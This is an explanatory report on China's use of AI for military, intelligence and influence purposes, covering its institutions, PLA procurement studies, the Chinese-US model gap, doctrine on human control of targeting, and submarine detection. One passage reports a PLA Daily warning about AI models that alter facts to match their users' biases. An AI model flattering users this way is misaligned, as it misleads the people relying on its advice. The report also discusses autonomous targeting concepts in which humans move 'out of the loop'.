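# China's use of AI for security and influence abroad, and its effects on global security

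## Who in China uses AI for security and influence, and how do outsiders know?

The Chinese state uses artificial intelligence (AI) in its armed forces and for hacking, covert propaganda and surveillance, and Chinese companies supply AI systems to customers in much of the world. Other governments worry that this will strengthen China's military and lead to more break-ins to their networks and more manipulation of their public debates. Another worry is that the United States and China, each afraid that the other will get ahead, may put AI into use before it is safe. Both worries are hard to assess because the Chinese government publishes little, and most of the people who publish evidence about China's activities have some stake in the dispute.

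### The institutions

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Its work abroad includes preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, watching foreign forces and breaking into foreign networks. PLA planners use the word "intelligentization" for the present stage of modernization, in which AI and related technologies become part of how the force fights. The Commission used to have seven members, but the removal of the generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli on 28 August 2026 left only two active, including Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, still counted two filled seats after the Party expelled 33 more people in late October. The purge's effect on the PLA's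 technology plans is not yet clear.

The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, recruits agents, hunts foreign spies and carries out much of the hacking that Western governments attribute to China. In June 2026, the US Justice Department (2026) announced that it had disabled 13 websites of fake consulting firms, which it linked to suspected Chinese agents seeking government secrets. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI assistant director, as saying that Chinese intelligence services use "AI-generated content to trick, recruit, or coerce" people with security clearances.

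The Ministry of Public Security runs China's police. Most of its surveillance is domestic, and it buys many of the camera and data systems that Chinese firms also sell abroad. It also pursues critics of the Communist Party who live in other countries. In 2023, US prosecutors charged more than thirty of its officers with using fake social media accounts to harass these critics.

Two Party departments work to shape opinion. The Central Propaganda Department directs the state media, including their foreign-language services. The United Front Work Department cultivates people outside the Party, such as leaders of Chinese communities overseas and foreign politicians. Much of this is open persuasion of the kind many governments practise. Such work becomes a covert influence operation when the organisers hide who they are.

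All of these bodies pay for outside help. In August 2026 US authorities seized internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The Justice Department traces the platforms to a group at a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, whose paying clients include both the Ministry of State Security and the PLA, according to Security Affairs' *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure*. Uren (2026), who analysed the FBI's affidavit for the website Lawfare, describes QScan as a distributed system for finding weak points in networks. The published account concerns hacking tools in general and makes no particular claim about AI. But if one supplier serves both the ministry and the PLA, investigators who find its tool in a victim's network cannot tell from the tool alone which of the two sent it.

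### Military-civil fusion and the PLA's suppliers

The Chinese military's use of civilian companies and universities is declared policy, known as military-civil fusion. It grew out of a programme that began in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, to help the economy and make the factories more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi has made it a pillar of defence policy. According to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, the policy aims to move civilian technology into the PLA and to make a sluggish defence industry compete by letting outsiders bid for contracts. Chinese officials now use the term less in public, though the aims have not changed.

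The largest public attempt to find out who sells AI to the PLA is a study by three researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. They collected 2,857 notices of contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. They used a list of Chinese keywords to find candidate notices. A second round of keywords and an OpenAI language model each classified the notices as AI-related or not, and a person decided when the two disagreed. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts and sorted them, by what each discloses about its ownership, into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning firms that report no state ownership.

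The old defence establishment still leads. China Electronics Technology Group, a state conglomerate that makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company. The institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92, and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities with long ties to the arms industry, won 114. Yet 243 of the 338 suppliers were nontraditional vendors. They won 764 contracts, more than either other group, but these were mostly small, averaging about $170,000, against $747,000 for the state-owned enterprises. iFlytek Digital won the most of these, with 20, including contracts for a speech translation system and decision-support software. It has close links to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which has been under US trade restrictions since 2019. Among civilian universities with international reputations, Shanghai Jiao Tong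 won 15 contracts and Tsinghua seven, one of them for software that generates virtual adversary targets for drones.

The contracts that list a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China's military budget runs to several hundred billion dollars a year, so the notices cover the open, low-value end of the market. "AI-related" is a broad label that includes drones, virtual reality and data processing. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of the vendors reporting no state ownership almost certainly have informal ties to the state. They also found that nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, close to the 63 per cent for state-owned enterprises, and took this as a sign of real competition. But each notice lists only the three best bids, so these win rates leave out an unknown number of losing bidders.

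The PLA published 1,039 such notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about a fifth (the study gives 16 per cent, which does not match its own counts). Two years of data are too few to show whether private firms' share has risen because of military-civil fusion, and the researchers leave the cause open. The data do show how wide the range of suppliers has become. This matters to foreign governments because, as CSET notes, the vast majority of these vendors and research institutions were not subject to US sanctions.

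### The technology, and how far China trails

Some of the AI that these bodies buy is narrow software that recognises faces, transcribes speech or steers a drone. The newer kind is the large language model, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. The same model can write a persuasive email in fluent Danish, summarise stolen documents or search software for flaws. A model that is given tools and allowed to carry out a task over many steps is called an agent.

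An AI model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called "weights". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private. Customers send requests to the companies' servers, where staff can study the logs and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model without the developer seeing what they do with it.

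Training or running a large AI model takes a lot of processing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Chinese developers have much less compute than their American rivals, partly because of US export controls. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its capacity. Moonshot published the model's weights, which let other organisations run K3 on their own machines.

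The most recent estimate of the gap between the two countries is based on Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time since a publicly available closed model first reached Kimi's score on an index that combines many tests. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days on 3 December, because it grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released to the public.

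Other measures give longer lags:

- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. For open-weight models of any nationality since January 2026, Epoch AI put the average at four months.
- The US government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring.
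- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the second figure is probably the better guide to general ability.

The gap between models can look much smaller when measured by score than by time. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that the model was three points behind the leader on another index when it launched in October. Chinese models can also lag further in a single skill than they do on average. In a preliminary US-British test of hacking ability in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent,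 according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). That result comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and CAISI gave it a wide margin of error.

A delay of three to eight months, roughly the range of the 2026 estimates, matters little to propagandists who need fluent text, because last year's models can produce it. It matters more to hackers looking for flaws that defenders have not yet fixed, since a few months can determine whether they succeed.

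### What the evidence can and cannot show

Procurement notices of the kind CSET used are good evidence of intent, because a buyer that misdescribes what it wants will get the wrong goods. They do not show whether the product arrived or worked, and secret programmes do not publish any. The analysts who study these notices are mostly American and write for policymakers in Washington, which affects the questions they ask more than the documents themselves.

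Outsiders can learn from Chinese military journals what officers think about AI, including their doubts. But an article does not necessarily reflect policy. Its author may be repeating an official slogan, arguing for a bigger budget or describing what the Americans do, and foreign readers easily mistake a proposal for a plan.

Leaked company files come closest to an inside view. In February 2024 an unknown person posted internal documents from I-Soon, a Shanghai hacking contractor, including chat logs, price lists and the names of government clients. Such files are valuable because their writers did not expect foreigners to read them. But the leaker may have chosen what to include, and sales material exaggerates what a product can do. The I-Soon files are more credible because US prosecutors later charged several of the company's employees, based on a separate investigation that found the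 same kind of business.

AI companies and social media platforms publish reports on accounts they have closed. Only the AI companies can read what a user typed into their models, so their reports are often the only direct record of how an operator used AI. But each company sees only its own customers, and none of them can see someone running an open-weight model on private hardware. The reports are therefore weak evidence of how common a practice is. Companies also don't usually release the signals that led them to blame China, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust.

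The American companies also benefit from reports of a Chinese threat, which support the case for export controls and government contracts and cast doubt on cheaper competitors. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape", Krywko reported. Chinese writers have noticed these incentives. The commentator She Zongming (佘宗明), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), described accusations of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as darts that Anthropic and its peers throw from the moral high ground. These incentives don't make a takedown report false. A company that publishes one also admits that its own product helped an attacker, which makes fabrication less likely.

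Intelligence agencies and prosecutors probably have the best evidence, but they publish the least of it. The FBI's affidavit on QTFY, the group in the Nanjing case, is sworn and names a company, though nobody from that company has contested it in court. Forecasts are weaker evidence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in its 2026 annual report that China is "highly likely" to use AI routinely for hacking by 2028, but readers cannot check that judgement. Agencies and governments also have an interest in defending their budgets and policies, in Beijing as much as in London or Washington.

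### Beijing's position

The Chinese government presents its military AI as defensive and restrained. In a December 2021 position paper for the United Nations, it called on states to keep weapon systems under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Foreign ministry spokespeople repeatedly say, more generally, that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" and develop for the good of all.

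The ministry denies all hacking accusations in nearly the same words. When the United States and Paraguay reported an intrusion into Paraguayan government systems in July 2026, the spokesperson Lin Jian replied that China opposes hacking and combats it in accordance with the law, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026). Lin used almost the same sentence in August about the Nanjing case and added that the American statement "lacks factual evidence", as quoted in Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). He did not address the company that the FBI had named. Because the ministry's denials take the same form whatever the charge, they don't help outsiders judge which accusations are sound.

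China's answer to the British forecast had more substance. Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, another spokesperson, called the forecast speculative and a pretext to curb China's AI development. She also said that the risks of AI in cybersecurity need new rules made at the United Nations. It is fair to call the forecast speculative, since it is about 2028.

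Chinese officials also accuse the United States of cyberattacks. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence that the US National Security Agency had attacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. Lin has complained that the American side has never responded, according to *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026), a report in the Party-run Global Times.

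## What does the Chinese military want from AI, and what can it do already?

The PLA wants AI mainly to find targets and to help its commanders decide faster than an opponent. It is paying for a wide range of experimental software for both purposes, and it has paraded uncrewed weapons and tested drone swarms. Public evidence of AI in everyday use is much narrower and comes mostly from warehouses and training.

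### The doctrine

In 2020 Xi Jinping summed up the PLA's modernization as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, with the goal of a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, explains how each stage builds on the one before. Mechanization gives the PLA modern ships, aircraft and vehicles in large numbers. Informatization links them, so that what one ship or aircraft detects becomes data that other units can use. Such a force produces more data than its staff can read. In the intelligentization stage, AI sorts the data, suggests decisions and steers some weapons.

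The PLA wants the data because of how it thinks wars are won. Its strategists see a modern military as a system whose parts depend on each other. In "system destruction warfare", the PLA would try to paralyse that system by striking its key nodes, such as command posts, communication networks and sensors. The Pentagon thinks this is probably the main theory behind China's way of war. The PLA plans to carry it out through "multi-domain precision warfare", in which it would gather information from land, sea, air, space and computer networks, use AI to find the weak points in the opponent's system, and strike them. It would have to act quickly, because the opponent can move a command post or switch to another network. Chinese and American officers both describe this as a race to get through the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) first.

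Xi repeated the goal at a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026. He told the PLA to make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and to "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, quoting Xinhua). He also called for rigorous testing under combat-like conditions. The word "gradually" suggests Xi does not think the PLA has such a system yet.

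### What the PLA asks companies to build

The most detailed public evidence of what the PLA wants comes from its requests for proposal, the notices in which it describes a product and invites bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from January 2023 to December 2024. It covers the same period as CSET's study of contract awards and uses the same method to identify AI-related documents. A language model translated each request into English and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and checked those requests against the Chinese text. They left most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and satellites to later papers.

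The PLA asked for AI in all these areas. It wanted programs that translate Ukrainian documents, recognise the voices of key leaders in recordings, and pass data between drones in a swarm. It also sought tools to track ships, submarines and satellites, as well as cyber tools, deepfakes and American-designed chips. One project to guard a base called for more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses.

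Most budgets were small, and many requests gave the supplier only three to six months to finish. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail. Some buyers may have wanted only small changes to existing software. Either way, no supplier could build a command system for a major war in that time and on that budget. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out start-ups. The PLA does not always insist on this, since it asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

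The figure of 9,000 is a poor measure of the size of the effort. The researchers counted hardware that might enable AI, as well as data collection and virtual reality. Their documents include both early announcements of planned purchases and formal tenders, so one project may appear more than once. They had no classified documents and found no requests for major weapons systems. Many requests were vague or covered several tasks, so the researchers did not count them by task. Their statements about what the PLA emphasises are judgements from reading the requests. The requests are no longer online, and CSET withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so outsiders cannot easily check those judgements. The researchers also could not tell which products the PLA received, or whether they worked.

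### From sensor data to a recommended strike

Many of the requests were for parts of a decision support system, software that gathers and analyses information and suggests options to a commander, who formally decides. The requests and PLA writings suggest how a complete system would deal with, say, a mobile missile launcher:

1. Satellites, drones and radars send in images and signals. Other programs collect news reports and social media posts.
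2. AI models clean up weak signals and mark anything that looks like a vehicle. The PLA has also asked for software that can pick out camouflaged soldiers.
3. A fusion program works out whether the shape in a satellite's radar image and the truck in a drone's video are the same object, and gives it one position on the map.
4. The system follows the object and estimates what it will do next. Researchers at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University have worked on predicting the intent of uncrewed systems, which could help a unit avoid wasting a missile on a decoy.
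5. The software compares the available weapons, estimates the damage that each would do, and recommends one.
6. The commander approves the strike or refuses it. Afterwards, another program compares images to estimate the damage.

Most of the targeting requests CSET found were for finding, identifying and tracking targets (steps 2 to 4), and a few were for assessing damage. These are also the tasks AI does best. Wang and colleagues argued that the AI of late 2025 was well suited to spotting and classifying objects, but lacked the understanding of physics, causes and risks that tactical decisions require. General-purpose models have improved considerably since then, so this assessment may already be out of date.

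Some PLA officers want the software to do more than recommend. Gao and Chen serve in an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan. In January 2025, they wrote in the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, about a method they called "order dispatch", a term from delivery apps. Headquarters would publish a live list of targets, and the system would assign each one to a weapon by itself. Gao and Chen were describing what AI could make possible, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the PLA had put anything like it into practice.

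Errors are also more likely to build up in a long chain of software. If five steps were each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the final recommendation would be right only about 77 per cent of the time. The commander seeing that recommendation might have no way to tell which step had gone wrong.

The PLA also wants AI to help with strategic decisions. Several of its requests were for systems to forecast unrest, political crises and natural disasters from press reports, social media posts and commercial data. One such system was to forecast "the future direction" of events from their time, place and circumstances. Anyone who knows that a military relies on public data can plant false information in it, which is harder to do with data from the military's own radars.

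### Swarms and uncrewed vehicles

In one request, the PLA sought a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. CSET does not say what the assets were or how many people would direct them, and it does not know whether anyone built the system.

A test shown on state television comes closer to evidence of a working capability. In January 2026 the broadcaster CCTV reported that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had tested their swarm software on real drones. It said one operator could control more than 200 drones, which could fly in precise formations and divide up tasks such as watching several targets. The number of drones is weak evidence on its own, because civilian light shows already fly thousands along programmed routes. Dividing up tasks is harder, especially when an enemy is jamming the radio links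 and shooting drones down. Wang and colleagues conclude that swarms are still in development, because PLA researchers are still publishing on basic problems such as planning routes and keeping formation.

At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the PLA also displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft. Published footage shows one of these jets, the GJ-11, flying with a piloted J-20 fighter. Viewers of a parade can see that a vehicle exists, but not how much of the driving, flying or aiming it does by itself.

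In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article based on their procurement research, CSET's researchers say that the PLA "is delivering" and give the development of drone swarms as an example. In the *Wish List*, published a month earlier, they state that they have no information on how well the systems perform. That more cautious position fits the evidence better.

The PLA's best-documented everyday use of AI is in logistics. Its army, navy and air force have all reported that local units use AI to manage warehouses, and some are moving towards fully automated ones. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed PLA publications from January 2024 to July 2025, also found many accounts of AI in teaching and simulated training. They found only conceptual discussion of using AI to make faster decisions in combat or having several AI-controlled machines work together. All these accounts come from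 official media, which have reason to leave out failures. Secrecy may partly explain why logistics is better documented than combat uses, since describing a warehouse is less risky for the PLA than describing a targeting system.

China's factories may matter more than its algorithms in drone warfare. China leads the world in making cheap drones, and the PLA is asking for large numbers of small ones. Even simple drones, each steered by a person, can overwhelm a defence if there are enough of them. In Ukraine, most drones are still flown by hand and do not coordinate with each other.

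### Chinese language models on military networks

The newest procurement records show that the PLA wants to use the same commercial language models as Chinese businesses. In November 2026 the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that includes PLA purchasing notices from October 2024 to July 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the main ones:

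- In October 2024 the PLA asked for the GLM models of the Beijing company Zhipu to run on a military office network.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could support development work with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May it described a project to write software and build AI agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models. All four had to work on an internal network with no internet connection.
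- In July it wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to draft medical records and assist with clinical decisions. It also specified DeepSeek for a cyber training facility.

The PLA can run open-weight models on isolated machines without the developer's cooperation, so a notice naming DeepSeek is not evidence that DeepSeek took part. The committees reported one possible direct link between the PLA and a developer. People associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that this showed a channel between the two, and did not say what the visitors discussed.

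The committees' Republican chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of US government contract work, so they had reason to stress military links. But they did not claim to have found DeepSeek used in a live military operation. The notices are good evidence that the PLA wants these models for office work, software development and perhaps command, but they don't show that a commander has used one to make a decision.

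Chinese military researchers have also trained domestic systems for defence on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents described in Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

### May AI replace the commander's judgement?

PLA writers have argued for years about AI's role in command. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, described a debate in which many expected officers and AI to share command, each making up for the other's weaknesses. The official line since then has been that AI assists commanders, who make the decisions.

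Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles for set phrases and found 45 articles in 2018 that gave the commander the final say over AI, and 153 in 2025. He concludes that as coverage of intelligent warfare grows, so does the emphasis on human command. But the number of articles about AI also grew, from 967 to 2,513, so the share that make this point rose only from about 5 to 6 per cent. Most of the increase therefore reflects the growth in writing about AI. As Lim points out, the newspaper speaks for the Central Military Commission, and its articles show what the institution has committed itself to in public, though they can't show what officers privately believe.

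The usual argument for keeping the commander in charge is that only a person can answer for the risks of war. Some PLA writers add a practical reason. *把握军事智能体建设规律* ("Grasping the laws of building military AI agents"), an August 2026 PLA Daily article by Kong Rui and two co-authors, carried by China Military Online, warns that officers who depend on AI may lose the ability to command. If the system then failed in battle, the force's fighting ability could collapse. The article also says that the more autonomy an agent has, the harder its behaviour is to predict. It calls for the PLA to spell out which tasks people must lead and which an agent may do alone.

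The argument for reducing human control is speed. Sheng Fei and two co-authors described how the human role would gradually shrink in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping how combat systems become intelligent"), a China Military Online article published in PLA Daily on 12 November 2026. People are at first "in the loop" and approve each step. Later they are "on the loop", supervising and able to intervene, and eventually they may be "out of the loop". Commanders would write the rules of engagement and set the limits of delegation in advance, and many small "micro decision centres" would then act by themselves. The article still calls the human the "final arbiter", but an army could keep that promise of human authority and still let machines choose the targets, since a commander who approved a set of rules last month has much less control over a particular strike than one who approves the strike itself.

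Sheng and the co-authors also proposed that the system pass stability tests before use and hand a case to a person whenever its confidence is low. The handover catches errors only if the system's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. They listed misjudgement, an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict among the dangers of autonomous weapons. Wang and colleagues had found little about escalation or uncontrolled AI in PLA publications up to mid-2025, so these 2026 articles suggest that PLA writers now discuss such risks more openly.

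Many foreign analysts think the PLA has an unusual reason to rely on machines, because its leaders don't trust their officers. The PLA itself speaks of "five incapables": some officers cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make an operational decision, deploy forces or handle the unexpected. Probasco and colleagues think decision support attracts the PLA partly as a remedy for this. Lim sees Xi's purges and the turn to AI as two results of the same distrust. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference about motives, and militaries that trust their officers are buying similar software. The remedy also has a weakness, because officers who cannot judge a situation will struggle to judge a machine's advice about it. PLA instructors have noticed the problem, and Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College has argued that AI is only as useful as the people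 who question it and know its limits.

### What stands in the way

CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* collected Chinese experts' views on the obstacles to military AI from 59 journal articles published between 2020 and 2022, before the current wave of language models. More recent PLA writing suggests that buying the technology has been easier than changing how units work. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to lead in the race for intelligentization"), a PLA Daily commentary of 25 November, Zhang (2026) complained that some units receive new equipment but still plan in the old way. Zhang wrote that advanced machines that cannot share data are only "technological ornaments", and that systems that stay in laboratories and on display stands do not make an army stronger. The commentary was meant to urge troops on, so it may exaggerate the problem, but the military's own newspaper would be unlikely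 to print such a complaint if the problem did not exist.

A shortage of good data is probably the hardest obstacle to remove. A targeting model needs examples of what it will have to identify in war, such as the radar signals of enemy weapons and images of enemy vehicles under camouflage. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and it can't download this material from the internet. PLA researchers say they lack data on air combat and the underwater environment. They propose to collect more during exercises, adapt models that can learn from few examples, and generate artificial data, though artificial data helps only to the extent that its designers correctly guess how an enemy will behave.

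Fraud in military procurement makes it harder for the PLA to know what it has bought. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister, for bribery. He had earlier run the department that buys the PLA's equipment. Software is especially easy to oversell, because a supplier can tailor it to the demonstration. Short trial contracts limit the loss from a bad purchase, but only if the testers are honest. The military's own newspaper, PLA Daily, has raised concerns about fabricated data, according to Lim. If units falsify their exercise results, models trained on those results will learn from false data.

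The purges have also removed experienced leaders from the top. Lim writes that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, who came under investigation in January 2026, were the last two PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. In August, Liu's post as chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, was still vacant. The only general left alongside Xi on the Central Military Commission made his career in discipline inspection. A joint command system needs someone with the authority to make the army, navy and air force share their data. The vacancy may delay that sharing, and it may also make software more attractive to Xi.

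Political control affects the people who would use the systems. In one request, the PLA asked for an AI tool to screen thousands of people's online activity for gambling and the use of software that bypasses China's internet controls. CSET could not tell whether the targets were soldiers. Officers who expect to be watched have good reason to tell their superiors what they want to hear, and AI models can do the same with their users. In June 2026, PLA Daily called for action against the "severe threat" of models that alter facts to match their users' biases, as Liu (2026) reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. A commander's officers and AI model could both confirm the same mistake.

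### How this compares with the United States

The US military wants most of the same things from AI as the PLA does. Both are working on uncrewed vehicles, software that searches satellite and drone images for targets, and AI that predicts when equipment will need repair. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, gives American commanders a shared picture of the battlefield and helps them select targets. Thunderforge is a US project for planning joint operations, and Replicator was a US plan to buy thousands of cheap, expendable drones. The PLA has requested close counterparts to several of these.

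According to *China's AI Arsenal*, the PLA also wants systems that follow world news, identify the political views of foreign populations and predict unrest. The paper presents this as a difference from the US military, but there is a partial American precedent. From 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded ICEWS, a system that used news reports to forecast rebellions and other political crises abroad.

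The formal rules on human control do not differ much either. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not define what level is appropriate. PLA Daily's promise that the commander decides is about as flexible.

The clearest difference is combat experience. American forces have used Maven to help choose targets for air strikes, and Israel and Ukraine have also used decision support systems in war, so their staff have had the chance to see where the software fails. The PLA has to learn this from exercises in which its own officers play the enemy.

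## How could Chinese military AI change a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear deterrence?

AI could make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous by exposing submarines that now stay hidden, giving commanders false warnings of an attack, or convincing Chinese leaders that they could win a war. The PLA is trying to find submarines and may eventually make the waters near China riskier for American submarines, but it is much less likely to threaten the US nuclear deterrent. The evidence on false warnings comes mostly from simulations. How AI would affect an attack depends on whether China tries to land troops on Taiwan or blockade it.

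### Finding submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, called second-strike capability. In a November 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that missile submarines are the safest means of retaliation because an attacker doesn't know where they are. They argued that AI's ability to give one country dominance will stay limited as long as its rivals can strike back.

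Attack submarines, which carry torpedoes and conventional missiles, could threaten an invasion fleet bound for Taiwan. In *Preserving America's Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific*, Seif (2026), who commands the US Navy's submarines, told a congressional commission that a single submarine can threaten a much larger surface force.

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most radio waves. Sound travels well under water, but it bends where the temperature or salinity changes, so a submarine can hide beneath a boundary between warm and cold water. Much of the software the PLA has asked for is therefore meant to describe the ocean itself. Probasco and colleagues found requests for software to predict currents and waves, map underwater temperature and salinity, and describe the ocean's background noise. With a record of the usual noise in an area, a computer can pick out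 a faint, unusual sound. Other software would identify normal shipping patterns from the position signals that most vessels broadcast. The PLA also wanted programs that recognise submarines in sonar data and help torpedoes home in on them. Ocean maps are also useful for fishing and research, but Probasco and colleagues assumed a military purpose because the buyer was the PLA.

AI can also combine weak clues from different sensors. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that a submarine is in a given patch of sea. A faint tone on a seabed microphone, a magnetic disturbance measured by a drone and an echo on a sonar buoy might each make a submarine ten times as likely. If the clues are independent, together they raise the chance to about 9 per cent, which may be enough to justify sending an aircraft. But clues often share a cause other than a submarine, such as a passing cargo ship, which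 makes noise and also disturbs the magnetic field.

China's plan for such a network is called "Transparent Ocean". *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) describes five layers: seabed sensors joined by cables, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI software called the "Deep Blue Brain" that combines the data. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that the system is still in research and prototyping, and that a transparent ocean is unlikely because communicating under water is difficult. A seabed sensor can send its data through a cable or a surface buoy, but an enemy can cut the cable or sink the buoy. It could also send the data as sound, but sound takes more than a minute to travel 100 kilometres and carries little information.

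According to the South China Morning Post, Chinese defence researchers published a study in August 2025 of an AI system that they said could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) suggested that the claim might be psychological warfare. The figure means little unless we also know the size of the area searched and the number of false alarms.

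Seif expects China's sensors to narrow the "stealth margin" of American submarines near chokepoints, but not to make the sea transparent. *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also describes a threat to American attack submarines inside the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Seif was asking Congress for more submarines and had reason to stress the danger, so his caution about transparency is more credible.

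American missile submarines don't need to enter those waters, because their missiles can reach China from the open Pacific. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could still make a disarming strike possible by the mid-2030s. An attacker would have to find nearly all the submarines at about the same time, since a single survivor could fire dozens of warheads.

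China's own ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is less secure. China has six missile submarines, and PLA academics worry that American surveillance will detect them as they leave port, according to Brookes (2026), who heads US naval intelligence. The Pentagon estimates that China's nuclear warheads number in the low 600s, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. China's newer submarine missiles can reach parts of the United States from protected waters near home, and seabed sensors could help guard the submarines there.

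A network that threatens American attack submarines might make China feel safer about its nuclear weapons. In a *Texas National Security Review* article, Horowitz (2026) argues that states confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack are less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. A state that fears a disarming attack has more reason to automate its response. Two American analysts, Lowther and McGiffin, argued for such automation in the United States in 2019, as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts.

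The PLA also asked for software to calculate a satellite's orbit, detect unusual movements and estimate what the satellite can do. Such software would help China protect its own satellites or attack others. The United States uses satellites to detect missile launches, so an attack on them could look like the start of a nuclear war even if China only wanted to blind American forces near Taiwan. However, CSET found few requests for AI to monitor space, and some of those it classed as targeting may use the Chinese word for "target" to mean only an object to observe.

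### Misreading a signal

Governments in a crisis signal through actions as well as words. They might move a carrier back, cancel an exercise or advise their citizens to leave, and each of these can be an attempt to avoid a fight or a preparation for one. The PLA has requested software that forecasts events from news and social media. Such software learns which events tend to come before others, but it has very few wars between major powers to learn from and no access to what diplomats explain in private. Probasco and colleagues conclude that if China comes to rely on such systems, the United States will need new ways of signalling to it.

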